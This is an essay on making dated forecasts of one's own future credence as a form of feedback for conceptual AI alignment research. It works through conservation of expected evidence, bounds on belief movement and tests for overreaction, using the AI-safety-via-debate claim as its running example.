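# Forecasting changes in one's own views as feedback on conceptual research

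## What it means to forecast a change in one's own view

A self-forecast is a dated, written probability distribution over one's own future credence in a stated claim. Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim at a given time. The forecaster writes down her credence today and her forecast of what it will be on a named later date. When that date arrives, she writes down her credence again. The difference between the new credence and the old one is her belief revision, and she can score the forecast against it.

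The practice is a proposed remedy for the lack of feedback in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Many of the field's questions cannot yet be settled by experiment, so a researcher can work for years without learning whether her judgment was good. Scoring her forecasts of her own views would give her feedback before anyone knows the right answers. That feedback may come too slowly to teach her much, since a forecast set for a year ahead gives one result a year. Scoring may also reward caution, because a researcher who never changes her mind can easily predict her own views. Few researchers have published such forecasts, and most of the relevant evidence comes from event forecasting, philosophy, psychology, and tests of language models.

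### Conceptual research and its missing feedback

Conceptual research uses argument, definition and proof to make progress on questions that no available experiment settles. For example, if an AI system far more capable than its developers behaved well in every test they could devise, would that be good evidence that it would keep behaving well once it could do serious harm? What distinguishes an agent with goals from a mechanism that merely has effects? Can a debate between two AI systems lead a judge to true answers that the judge could not have checked alone? People have written a good deal about all three questions, but there are no established answers to look up.

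The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they check whether a number, such as a model's error rate, improves. In what he calls normal science they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research they can only think and argue, and nothing later shows whether they were right: "you argue, you come to a view, and … that's it." Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual research in this sense, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check it by its predictions and its mathematics.

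He also counts mathematics as normal science, because people check proofs reliably. The definition above still includes proof, because in alignment a proof often doesn't resolve the disputed part. Mathematicians can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions while researchers still disagree about whether those assumptions fit real AI systems and real people.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the feedback is missing. A researcher who wants to make a model more capable trains it, measures it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. The equivalent measurement in alignment would be whether a deployed system takes harmful actions its developers never wanted, and nobody can safely run that test on a system capable of catastrophe. Researchers therefore work with stand-ins (honesty evaluations, probes of a model's internals,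 trials on weaker models) and then have to judge what the results imply, which is the step where human judgment is weakest. The paper is mainly about research done by AI agents, but this part of its argument applies equally to research done by people.

Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment research with physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Their judgment was poor, but they had a way to discover their mistake. Alignment researchers are much less able to discover theirs. At any given moment, most of their results could be right or most could be wrong, and they might be unable to tell which.

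A conceptual researcher gets some response to her work, mainly from colleagues. Their response is a weak guide to its quality because, as Carlsmith points out, people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Some questions become testable later, as some in the debate literature have, but by then she may have built years of further work on her answer. The essay *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* puts research on reducing existential risk among the important work with the worst feedback loops.

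### An example: can debate find the truth?

The question about debate goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each system tries only to win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point in dispute, without comparing all the world's destinations. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei regard as open to test in any particular setting.

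Suppose a researcher assigns a 40% probability to the claim that a debate between two AI systems can, in principle, lead a judge to true answers the judge could not check alone. Irving and colleagues have already proved a claim worded that loosely. They showed that a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching perfectly played debates. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. But their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that an honest opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

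*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives rules that avoid the problem when the honest side has a stable argument, meaning one where tiny changes in its parts don't alter the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems, with an example that shows why stability helps. One debater, Alice, argues that most papers in a field support some assumption by claiming that two thirds of them do. If no majority supports it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent Bob can pick at random from the papers she listed as supportive, and each pick has at least a one in four chance of being a false entry. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check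 all 50 to find it.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better than theirs as long as the rules treat human judgment as a black box, which one can query without knowing anything about how it works.

So the researcher has to say which part of the question she thinks is still open. She could write, "Under some rules of debate, the honest side, with no more computing power than its opponent, convinces a competent human judge at least nine times in ten on questions of the form 'does this safety argument hold?' that the judge could not have answered alone." The theorems don't settle this claim, because nobody has shown that safety arguments can be broken into stable pieces, or that human judges are reliable enough on those pieces. With this wording, a credence of 40% is reasonable.

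### The parts of a self-forecast

Her self-forecast has four parts.

| Part | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The debate claim, in the tighter wording |
| Credence today | 40% |
| Distribution for a year ahead | 25% on being at 20%; 50% on being still at 40%; 25% on being at 60% |
| Triggers | If someone proves a guarantee for unstable arguments by assuming more about how human judges err: 60%. If someone finds an error in the theorems on stable arguments and nobody has repaired it by the date: 20% |

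The wording of the claim matters because she will have to judge it again after a year of reading and argument, when "debate works" may mean something different to her. *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, a guide to making useful predictions, recommends deciding in advance how to tell whether a prediction came true and when to check. A self-forecast already includes the date to check, but telling whether it came true depends on whether she still reads the claim in the same way.

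The 40% expresses her uncertainty about debate, while the distribution expresses her uncertainty about what she will read and work out in the coming year and how far it will persuade her. A colleague who had studied the subject for a decade might also be at 40% and be 90% confident of staying there, while a newcomer at 40% might expect to end up almost anywhere. If she is consistent, her distribution must average out to her present credence, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. It does, since a 25% chance of ending up at 20%, a 50% chance of 40% and a 25% chance of 60% average out to 40%.

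*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a report on a 2019 trial, explains that a person can be uncertain about her own degree of uncertainty because she might arrive at the right number with unlimited time to think, but until then she can only guess what it is. In the trial, the independent researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand took ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, along with one about the book's overall reliability. She spent three minutes on each, drawing a probability distribution for what her credence would be after ten more hours of research. This is the closest thing to a scored self-forecast in ordinary research. Her distributions did badly, much worse than the pooled guesses of outsiders trying to predict her verdicts.

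A trigger is a specific event or argument that the forecaster writes down in advance, along with the credence she expects to hold if it occurs. Triggers let her learn from a wrong forecast. If her credence has moved to 20% and neither trigger has occurred, something she had not thought of changed her mind, and she can look for it. If a trigger has occurred and her credence has not moved, she has to explain why she expected it to.

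Triggers need to be worded as carefully as the claim. An early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition. The trigger "someone finds an error in the main theorem" would have committed the researcher to a large drop in credence even though the error was fixed. This is why her table includes the condition that the error still stand on the date.

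### How it differs from its neighbours

People often forecast their own later judgments, such as whether they will still trust their first impression of someone after getting to know them, or whether in two months they will think repainting the kitchen was worth it. Both examples come from Julia Galef's essay *16 types of useful predictions*. Only the forecaster can say how these forecasts came out, but Galef still thinks they are useful because the answer is usually clear enough when the time comes. It is harder to tell what one's credence is, because the difference between 40% and 50% on the debate claim is so slight that a researcher could sincerely report either.

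An event forecast is about something whose outcome doesn't depend on what the forecaster thinks. "By this time next year someone will have published a debate protocol with a guarantee for unstable arguments" is an event forecast, and anyone who knows the literature could mark it right or wrong. A self-forecast is about the researcher's own later judgment of a claim, so its score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim about debate is false and her confidence in it is now below 60%. If she gives high odds to being at 60% in a year, and she is, she has forecast well but moved further from the truth.

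Predicting the result of an experiment is a special case of forecasting an event, and alignment researchers can do a fair amount of it. Irving and colleagues tried a toy debate in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness than hearing from a single AI adviser or seeing the answer alone. The paper describes this as a narrower prerequisite of the full case for debate, and tests it in domains where someone can verify the answers. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers to compare against, but the full case for debate concerns questions for which no such answers exist. A researcher could therefore predict every one of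 these results correctly and still be wrong about how much they should change her view of debate. In a self-forecast she has to state the size of that change, for instance by writing that a clear success in verifiable domains would only take her from 40% to 45%.

In *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, a doctoral student in AI safety reports, among other changes, having become less worried that early advanced AI systems will scheme against people and less excited about conceptual research. One reader replied that almost all the changes were predictable for someone trying to fit in with a congenial group of colleagues. The student thought there were good reasons for the changes but conceded that the influence of those reasons was hard to separate from that of wanting to fit in. A record written afterwards does little to settle this disagreement, because almost any change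 can look predictable in hindsight. A forecast made at the start of the doctorate would at least have shown whether the student expected these changes.

A self-forecast needs terms as specific as a bet's. A reader who commented on Galef's essay regularly bets a dollar on disagreements, and finds that this forces people to agree on concrete terms. He first claimed that a Boeing 747 burns 30,000 pounds of fuel an hour, but by the time his friend would take the bet, he was claiming only that a fully loaded one burns more than 10,000 in standard cruising. They could settle that bet by looking up the figure. Two people who bet on the debate claim would have nothing to look up, and if they bet on the researcher's future credence instead, she could win by reporting whichever number favored her side. She could also make her self-forecast come out well just by writing 40% again, because nobody else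 can observe her credence.

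## What a consistent forecast of one's own credence must look like

Conservation of expected evidence, the rule that the researcher's forecast must average out to her present credence of 40%, follows from elementary probability. She can still think a rise more likely than a fall, or the reverse, as long as the less likely change is the larger one. The rule is therefore weaker than many people think, but it does limit how far she can expect her credence to move.

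### Where the rule comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the rule from the law of total probability. Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. H can be true with E or true without E, and these cases don't overlap, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The chance of H and E together is the chance of E multiplied by the chance of H given E. Doing the same for the other term gives:

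P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is her credence today. If she will respond to evidence as she now thinks she should, then P(H given E) is the credence she will hold after seeing E, and P(H given not E) is the credence she will hold after learning that E did not turn up. The right side is therefore the average of her possible later credences, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The same argument works for any number of outcomes.

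In the debate forecast, she put weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on ending the year at 20%, 40% and 60%. Suppose she reads some promising drafts and changes the weights to 10%, 50% and 40%. The weighted average then rises from 40% to 46% (2 + 20 + 24). If she still writes 40% as her credence today, she has to change either that number or the forecast.

She could move to 46% now. "Still at 40%" would then be a fall of six points, so a year in which nothing happened would count as mild evidence against the claim. Or she could stay at 40% and decide that good news would persuade her less than she had thought. With the same weights, the top outcome would have to be 45% instead of 60%. Lowering the bad-news outcome wouldn't be enough, because even a fall to zero would leave the average at 44%. The rule has exceptions, so she could also explain why she expects something other than evidence to move her.

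Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. It treated fear and calm in prison the same way. People at any one trial heard only half of each argument, but Spee attended enough trials to hear both halves. A researcher attached to debate could make the same mistake by counting a successful experiment in its favor and blaming every failure on badly chosen rules. If she writes down beforehand how each result would change her credence, she will notice that they can't both raise it.

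In a 2023 essay on AI risk, Carlsmith shows how someone who breaks the rule can lose money. A man thinks that if a certain future AI model turns out to be frighteningly capable, the chance of an AI catastrophe will be 20%. He agrees that in that event he will sell a ticket for 30 dollars that pays 100 dollars if the catastrophe happens. He expects a profit, because at 20% the ticket would be worth only 20 dollars. But when he sees how capable the model is, he becomes frightened and raises his estimate to 50%. He now has to sell a ticket he values at 50 dollars for 30.

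Carlsmith thinks people get into this position by giving one overall number without working out what they would think in each case. In his example, someone is 80% confident that the model will be frighteningly capable, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The weighted average is 42%, but if asked for a single figure while the model is still far off, the same person might say 10%. The researcher can guard against this by estimating her credence under each outcome separately and comparing the weighted average with the single number she would otherwise have given.

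### Predicting the direction of a change

A consistent person's credence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. She can still know which way her credence will probably move, because the rule constrains only the average. People often restate the rule as "you can't predict which way you will change your mind". *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests how AI agents revise their beliefs, introduces it in nearly those words, though its formal condition also concerns only the average. A martingale property also appears in work on calibration, where a forecaster is calibrated if, for example, her 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proves that when a forecaster keeps updating her prediction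 of a single observation, a strong form of calibration is equivalent to such a property.

Carlsmith's counterexample is a person about to open the newspaper who is 99% confident that a candidate has won an election. She should be 99% confident that her credence will rise by one point, to 100%. She can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall 99 points instead. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly.

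Abram Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the example of a universal law that someone mostly believes. A counterexample could turn up at any time and destroy the belief, so every day without one should strengthen it slightly. The believer can be as confident that her credence will rise as she is in the law. Demski notes that the popular version of the rule is exactly right when the credence is 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way, which may be why it sounds plausible.

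A researcher's confidence in a proof behaves like belief in a universal law. Suppose she is 90% confident that a theorem about debate is correct, and thinks that if it contains an error, readers have a 50% chance of finding it within a year. She should then see a 5% chance that someone finds an error and her credence drops to zero, and a 95% chance that nobody does and her credence rises to 94.7%. She should expect the rise but not move to 94.7% today, because the chance of a drop to zero keeps her average future credence at 90%.

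Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a good forecaster's estimates can move steadily in one direction. Only the mean of her later credence has to match her present one, and the distribution around that mean is often skewed. If the question is whether a war will break out by a given date, each quiet week leaves less time for it to start, so she will usually be lowering her estimate a little, with a small chance of having to raise it a lot. Lewis is responding to the view, held by many people, that such a trend is a sign of slow thinking. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" when a better reasoner would have made the whole change years earlier.

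Skew can have causes other than deadlines. Lewis considers a forecaster who in January 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. If the considerations she has met so far favor Macron on balance, the next one probably will too. Lewis supposes that a favorable one would raise her estimate to 63% and an unfavorable one would lower it to 54%. For her expected estimate to stay at 60%, the favorable one must be twice as likely, so her estimates would often climb steadily.

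Lewis recommends telling a sensible climb from a sluggish one by checking calibration across many settled questions. That is little help with the debate claim, which may never be settled. The researcher can still check many questions for drift, meaning an average revision in one direction that she could have predicted. If her small rises are justified, rare large falls should also appear over enough questions. Suppose she makes independent forecasts, each giving 99% to a slight rise and 1% to a collapse. If these probabilities are right, 100 forecasts would pass without a collapse 37% of the time, which should hardly worry her, but 300 would do so only 5% of the time.

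Lewis's general point is that a person who expects to become better informed should expect to move towards the truth. Her forecast determines how far she should expect to move. By her own estimate, the debate claim is true in 20% of the cases where she ends the year at 20%, 40% of those where she ends at 40%, and 60% of those where she ends at 60%. Her average credence at the end of the year is 45% in the cases where the claim is true and about 37% in those where it is false. She therefore expects a year's work to bring her only three to five points closer to the truth on average.

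Since she thinks the claim is more likely false than true, she may well find a skewed forecast more natural than her symmetrical one. She could assign a two-thirds chance to her credence being 30% and a one-third chance to its being 60%. The mean is still 40%, but she now thinks her credence will probably fall.

### When an unlikely claim will probably look likelier

A person can consistently predict that she will probably become less confident in the answer she thinks more likely. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger on a river boat is 80% confident that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile down the river will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is now 8%, but it will probably rise. There is an 80% chance that she will pass the first mile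 without seeing a sign, which would raise it to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign, which would lower it to zero.

This can happen whenever a claim depends on several conditions and the most likely one is settled first. The debate claim depends on whether anyone can break safety arguments into stable pieces, and on whether human judges are reliable enough on those pieces. Suppose the researcher gives the first condition 80% and, if it holds, the second 50%, so her credence in the claim is 40%. If she expects to learn about the stable pieces this year and about the judges much later, her credence has an 80% chance of rising to 50% this year and a 20% chance of falling to zero. She should expect that she will probably end the year more optimistic, even though she thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

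Carlsmith points out that the example works only if the passenger can't hear how big the waterfall is until she is close. If news about the judges could reach the researcher early, some of it would probably be bad, and her rise to 50% would be less predictable. Also, a passenger who sees no sign can justify only a two-point rise on that basis, not a jump to 50%.

### What a quiet year should do

Demski also points out that the chance of seeing some evidence has to be balanced by the chance of not seeing it, and that it is a mistake to require a chance of seeing evidence of the opposite. A test that can confirm a claim therefore doesn't have to be able to refute it, as long as it can also give no result. His main example is checking whether he is dreaming. When he is awake and looks around carefully, he can tell that he is awake. When he is asleep, he almost never thinks to check, so the check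 almost never shows him that he is dreaming. He still considers it a good test because he completes it only when he is awake.

One of the triggers in the debate forecast is a proof that extends the guarantee to unstable arguments. The alternative is a year without such a proof, and the researcher has to decide what her credence would be after that year. She doesn't have to imagine someone proving that no such guarantee is possible, which may be much harder.

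Her original table passes this test only because its triggers are equally likely. A 25% chance of a proof that raises her credence by 20 points balances a 25% chance of an unrepaired error that lowers it by 20 points, so if neither happens she can stay at 40%. Suppose instead that she gives an unrepaired error only a 5% chance and leaves the proof at 25%. There is then a 70% chance that neither happens within the year, and in that case she must lower her credence to about 34% for the average to be 40%. She could easily forget to do this when the date comes, because nothing has happened to remind her. If she lowers her credence only after bad news, it will drift upwards.

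### How far a credence can be expected to travel

The rule also limits the chance of a large change. If a person's credence is p, the chance that it will ever reach some higher value q is at most p/q.

To prove this, imagine a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true, and suppose the researcher can always buy or sell it at a price equal to her credence. She buys one today for p and plans to sell it as soon as the price reaches q, or on a fixed final date if that hasn't happened by then. The expected next change in the price is always zero, so no rule for when to sell can make or lose money on average, and she must expect to get back exactly p. She gets at least q if the price reaches q, and at least zero otherwise. The chance of reaching q, multiplied by q, therefore can't exceed p, so the chance is at most p/q.

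From 40%, she has at most a 67% chance of ever reaching 60%, a 50% chance of ever reaching 80%, and a 42% chance of ever reaching 95%. She gives the opposite claim 60%, so by the same argument she has at most a 75% chance of ever dropping to 20% and a 63% chance of ever dropping to 5%. These limits cover any time from now on, whereas her self-forecast is about a single date. She might reach 60% in the spring and be back at 40% by the end of the year.

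These limits are loose for a credence in the middle of the range but severe for a very low one. Carlsmith applies them to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in five million. Anyone who holds that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. Someone who says "one in a thousand, until I see it in a respected journal" has a similar problem. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and it would take him above 1%, he should already be above one in a thousand. The limits apply equally to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% can assign at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

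In *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (2013), the mathematician David Aldous compared a version of this bound with real prices. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay 100 if an event happens, so the price can serve as a shared credence. When several candidates compete for one place, their prices add up to about 100. If the prices all start below some level b and move without large jumps, the expected number of candidates who ever reach b is 100/b. Aldous checked this against the 2012 race for the Republican presidential nomination, which seemed to have an unusual number of candidates who rose and then collapsed. Three candidates had reached a price of 33.3 and five had reached 20, both exactly as expected. The counts at lower prices were somewhat higher than expected, with nine candidates reaching 16.6 where six were expected, and ten reaching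 12.5 where eight were expected. He concluded that a race without a clear favorite should look roughly like this one.

A person can reason well and still at some point be very confident of something false. In *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) calculated how often this should happen to a forecaster whose probabilities are right at every stage. In a contest between two teams, the eventual loser should at some point reach a 90% chance of winning in about 11% of games, provided neither team starts above 90%. The same formula applies to the debate claim. If the claim is false and the researcher will eventually find that out, there is up to a one-in-six chance that her credence reaches 80% first.

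Pipping-Gamón and Wyner then examined the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published between 2018 and 2024. In 1,832 American football games, the peaks fitted the formula. In 8,261 professional basketball games, the losing teams had reached high probabilities too often. Peaks that should have occurred in at most 10% of games occurred in 13%. Either overreaction to events on the court or flaws in the published data could explain the excess.

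### How much movement to expect

The bound concerns how far a credence moves from its starting point, but a credence can also move a lot by going back and forth. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, gives an exact rule for how much of this movement a consistent person should expect. They measure movement by summing the squared changes in the credence over a period. A jump from 40% to 60% counts as 0.2², or 0.04, while the same rise in two ten-point steps counts as 0.02. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no claim by p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and falls to zero at certainty.

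They proved that, for a consistent person, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In one of their examples, someone watches two fair coins tossed in turn and wants to know whether both will land heads. She starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50%, and the second coin then takes her to 100% or to zero. Her total movement is 5/16 either way. The first coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so her expected movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in her uncertainty from 3/16 to zero.

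The proof takes a line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to q, then:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, p is already known and p − q averages zero by conservation of expected evidence, so the left side must also average zero. This holds for every step, so it also holds for the sum of any sequence of steps.

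The researcher's uncertainty about debate is now 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. In a year it will be 0.16 if she has fallen to 20%, and 0.24 if she is at 40% or 60%. Her weighted average of these is 0.22, so she expects her uncertainty to fall by 0.02. Her expected movement is also 0.02, because there is an even chance of a 20-point change, which counts as 0.04. With the inconsistent weights of 10%, 50% and 40%, she would still expect a movement of 0.02, but her uncertainty would fall by only 0.008.

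The figure of 0.02 applies however often she records her credence during the year. If she records it every month and it moves five points each time, the squared changes add up to 0.03, which is 50% more than she forecast. One such year proves little, since 0.02 is an average. But if most of her years look like that, either she is learning more than she expects to or her changes of mind are partly noise.

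She can also compare the movement she expects this year with the total she should expect from now on. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so that total is at most 0.24, however many years it covers. By expecting 0.02 this year, she is predicting that the year's work will go about a twelfth of the way to settling the claim.

### Testing for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin turned their result into a test. An observer records many sequences of credences and divides the total movement by the total fall in uncertainty. For consistent people, the ratio should be close to 1. The observer doesn't need to know what evidence the people saw or what they should have concluded from it, which makes the test attractive for questions without known answers. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to three sets of data, all about events.

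| Whose credences | Subject | Number of credences | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters | 291 geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| The algorithm of the baseball website FanGraphs | 11,753 games, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 0.931 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair | 286,257 sporting events, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 1.046 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than what they learned justified. This was partly a personal trait, since those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. The baseball algorithm's forecasts moved about 7% too little. The betting prices were close to consistent, and the ratio fell to 1.012 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small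 trades.

Noise in what people report can cause excess movement. Suppose the researcher's considered view stays the same but the number she writes down varies randomly around it, with a standard deviation of five points. This is quite likely for someone who can hardly tell 40% from 45%. Each time she reports, the noise in the old and new numbers together adds 0.005 on average to the squared change. If she reports once a year, this adds a quarter to the 0.02 of movement she expects from learning. If she reports monthly, it adds 0.06 over the year, three times the movement she expects from learning. The measured fall in uncertainty hardly changes because, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* notes, the noise affects the uncertainty equally at the start and at the end.

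Augenblick and Rabin doubt that noise of this kind explains the volunteers' results, because the random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points for credences near 50%. They also argue that if a person's real opinion fluctuates that much, the fluctuation is itself a failure to reason consistently.

The other common cause is overreaction. Someone who reads too much into each piece of news changes her credence too far and then has to move it back. People who forget earlier evidence and judge mostly by the latest also move too much. Those who underreact, or who interpret new evidence to suit what they already think, tend to move too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and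 financial markets. If the same is true of arguments, a conceptual researcher would change her mind too much over ordinary papers and conversations, and too little over a decisive theorem.

The test can miss predictable revisions when p is near 50%, because the excess in the algebra above is multiplied by 2p − 1, which is zero at 50%. A person who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, although her revisions would be entirely predictable. The test detects a tendency to slip back towards 50%. Averaging the revisions is a better way to find drift in one direction. The rule that the average revision should be zero is also the basis of the *Martingale Score* (2025), which measures whether a language model's changes of view are predictable from its starting opinion.

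It is also much harder to show that someone moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. An observer who starts with 50% credence that he will win raises it slightly each day he avoids one. If he wins, her squared changes add up to almost nothing, even though she updated correctly. A single record of small movements therefore cannot prove that a person is too stubborn. With 200 independent questions that all start at 50% and are eventually settled, the squared changes should total about 50, and a total below 14.6 would be suspicious. With 20 questions, their method gives no lower limit.

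A single researcher will rarely have enough data to reach either verdict. In simulations where an agent overreacted moderately to a long series of signals, the test detected the error 10% of the time with 10 sequences and 62% of the time with 100. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. With movement of 0.02 per question per year, the researcher would need 150 years of records on one question, or 15 years on ten.

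### Many small steps or a few jumps

Expected movement sets the total of the squared changes, but many small changes or a few large ones can produce the same total. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* (Thomas Kwa, 2024) considers a person who gives a 50% chance to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity and who changes her mind one percentage point at a time until the question is settled. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 and each step reduces it by 0.0001 on average, so she should expect about 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice, because some of the evidence will come in large pieces.

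Lawrence Chan objected that the average can mislead. From 99%, the expected number of one-point steps is 99, but there is an even chance that the first step reaches 100%. He also thought the result depended too much on the size of the steps. Starting from 50%, the expected number is 2,500 with one-point steps but only 25 with ten-point steps. Evidence may also come in one rare jump. Suppose the 50% is the chance of a catastrophe that is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years and cannot happen after that. Each week without a catastrophe lowers the credence by about a tenth of a point, and only the catastrophe would change it by more than one point.

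After they discussed it, Kwa summarized what they agreed on. Some but not all models imply a one-point change in most weeks. Chan's model, in which no evidence arrives until the end, almost never fits a sufficiently capable forecaster. Many models that mix small steps with occasional big ones still imply a one-point change in many weeks. Chan remained unsure whether most people can make so many reasonable small changes. They advised against trying to make a one-point change every week, because it is better to think about the question itself than about how often one's answer changes.

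One reader applied the calculation to himself. His estimate often moved by five points in one to three weeks, mainly, he thought, because of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows). Starting from 50%, he should expect about 100 five-point steps before the question was settled, or ten a year if that took ten years. He concluded that he was changing his mind too much. Kwa partly agreed, but expected real evidence to keep arriving as researchers spent months studying each new model.

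For the debate claim, an expected movement of 0.02 could come equally well from about 200 one-point changes over the year, or four a week, or from an even chance of a single 20-point jump. Both of the researcher's triggers are jumps, since she would probably learn of a proof or a fatal error in a single day. Her own reading and thinking would more likely change her credence in small steps. If she expects to be persuaded mainly by reading and thinking, she should spread her forecast over the values between 20% and 60% instead of putting it all on three values.

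### What is left to forecast

Many different forecasts have a mean of 40%. They express quite different expectations about the coming year.

| Forecast for a year ahead | Chance of a rise | Chance of a fall | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be at 40% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 25% on 20%, 50% on 40%, 25% on 60% | 25% | 25% | 0.02 |
| Two chances in three on 30%, one in three on 60% | 33% | 67% | 0.02 |
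| 80% on 50%, 20% on 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |

To choose among them, the researcher has to estimate how much she will learn, which determines the spread. A wide forecast means she expects the year to reduce her uncertainty a good deal. If she plans to work on something else, or thinks nobody will publish much on debate, her forecast should be narrow. She also has to choose the skew, which depends on which parts of the question she expects to resolve first and whether the likely news is good or bad.

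She can also forecast the timing by writing distributions for several dates. If the main results are due at a conference in July, her forecast for June might be narrow and her forecast for August wide. Each forecast must average out to 40%, and the variance of a later one can't be smaller than that of an earlier one, because expected movement accumulates. She can't consistently expect to have serious doubts in the spring and also be certain of returning to exactly 40% by December, because that certainty would leave her no reason to be anywhere but 40% in the spring.

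To connect the distribution to particular events, she needs to give each trigger a probability as well as the credence she would move to if it happened. Suppose she thinks a proof for unstable arguments has only a 15% chance of appearing this year. She has put 25% on being at 60%, so the remaining 10% must come from something she hasn't named. That 10% accounts for 0.004 of her expected movement of 0.02, or a fifth. She can try to work out what it might be, or leave it in the forecast as an estimate of how often she is persuaded by things she didn't foresee.

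## When a foreseeable change of view is not a mistake

Suppose the researcher is at 40% on the debate claim today, but her forecast for a year ahead averages 60%. Conservation of expected evidence requires the two numbers to match, so the usual advice is to move to 60% now. The advice has three premises:

1. She knows that her credence in a year will be 60% on average.
2. That credence will rest on everything she knows now, plus whatever she learns in the meantime.
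3. She will have reasoned well from it.

If all three are true, her later self is like a colleague who has read everything she has read and a year's worth more. She would defer to such a colleague, so she should defer to her later self. But people often foresee changes of view that they see no reason to make early. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst recalls having books by Thomas Piketty and Steven Pinker on his shelf. He could easily predict that reading Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and reading Piketty would make him less so.

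### The reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen turned the argument into a principle in his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*. His reflection principle requires a person's present credence to match the credence she expects to hold later. The exact version covers each possible later credence r separately:

P(claim, given that I will be at r) = r

If the researcher supposes only that her credence in the claim will be 60% in a year, she should think the claim 60% likely on that supposition. If she follows this rule for every credence she might have in a year, the average of those credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, will equal her present credence.

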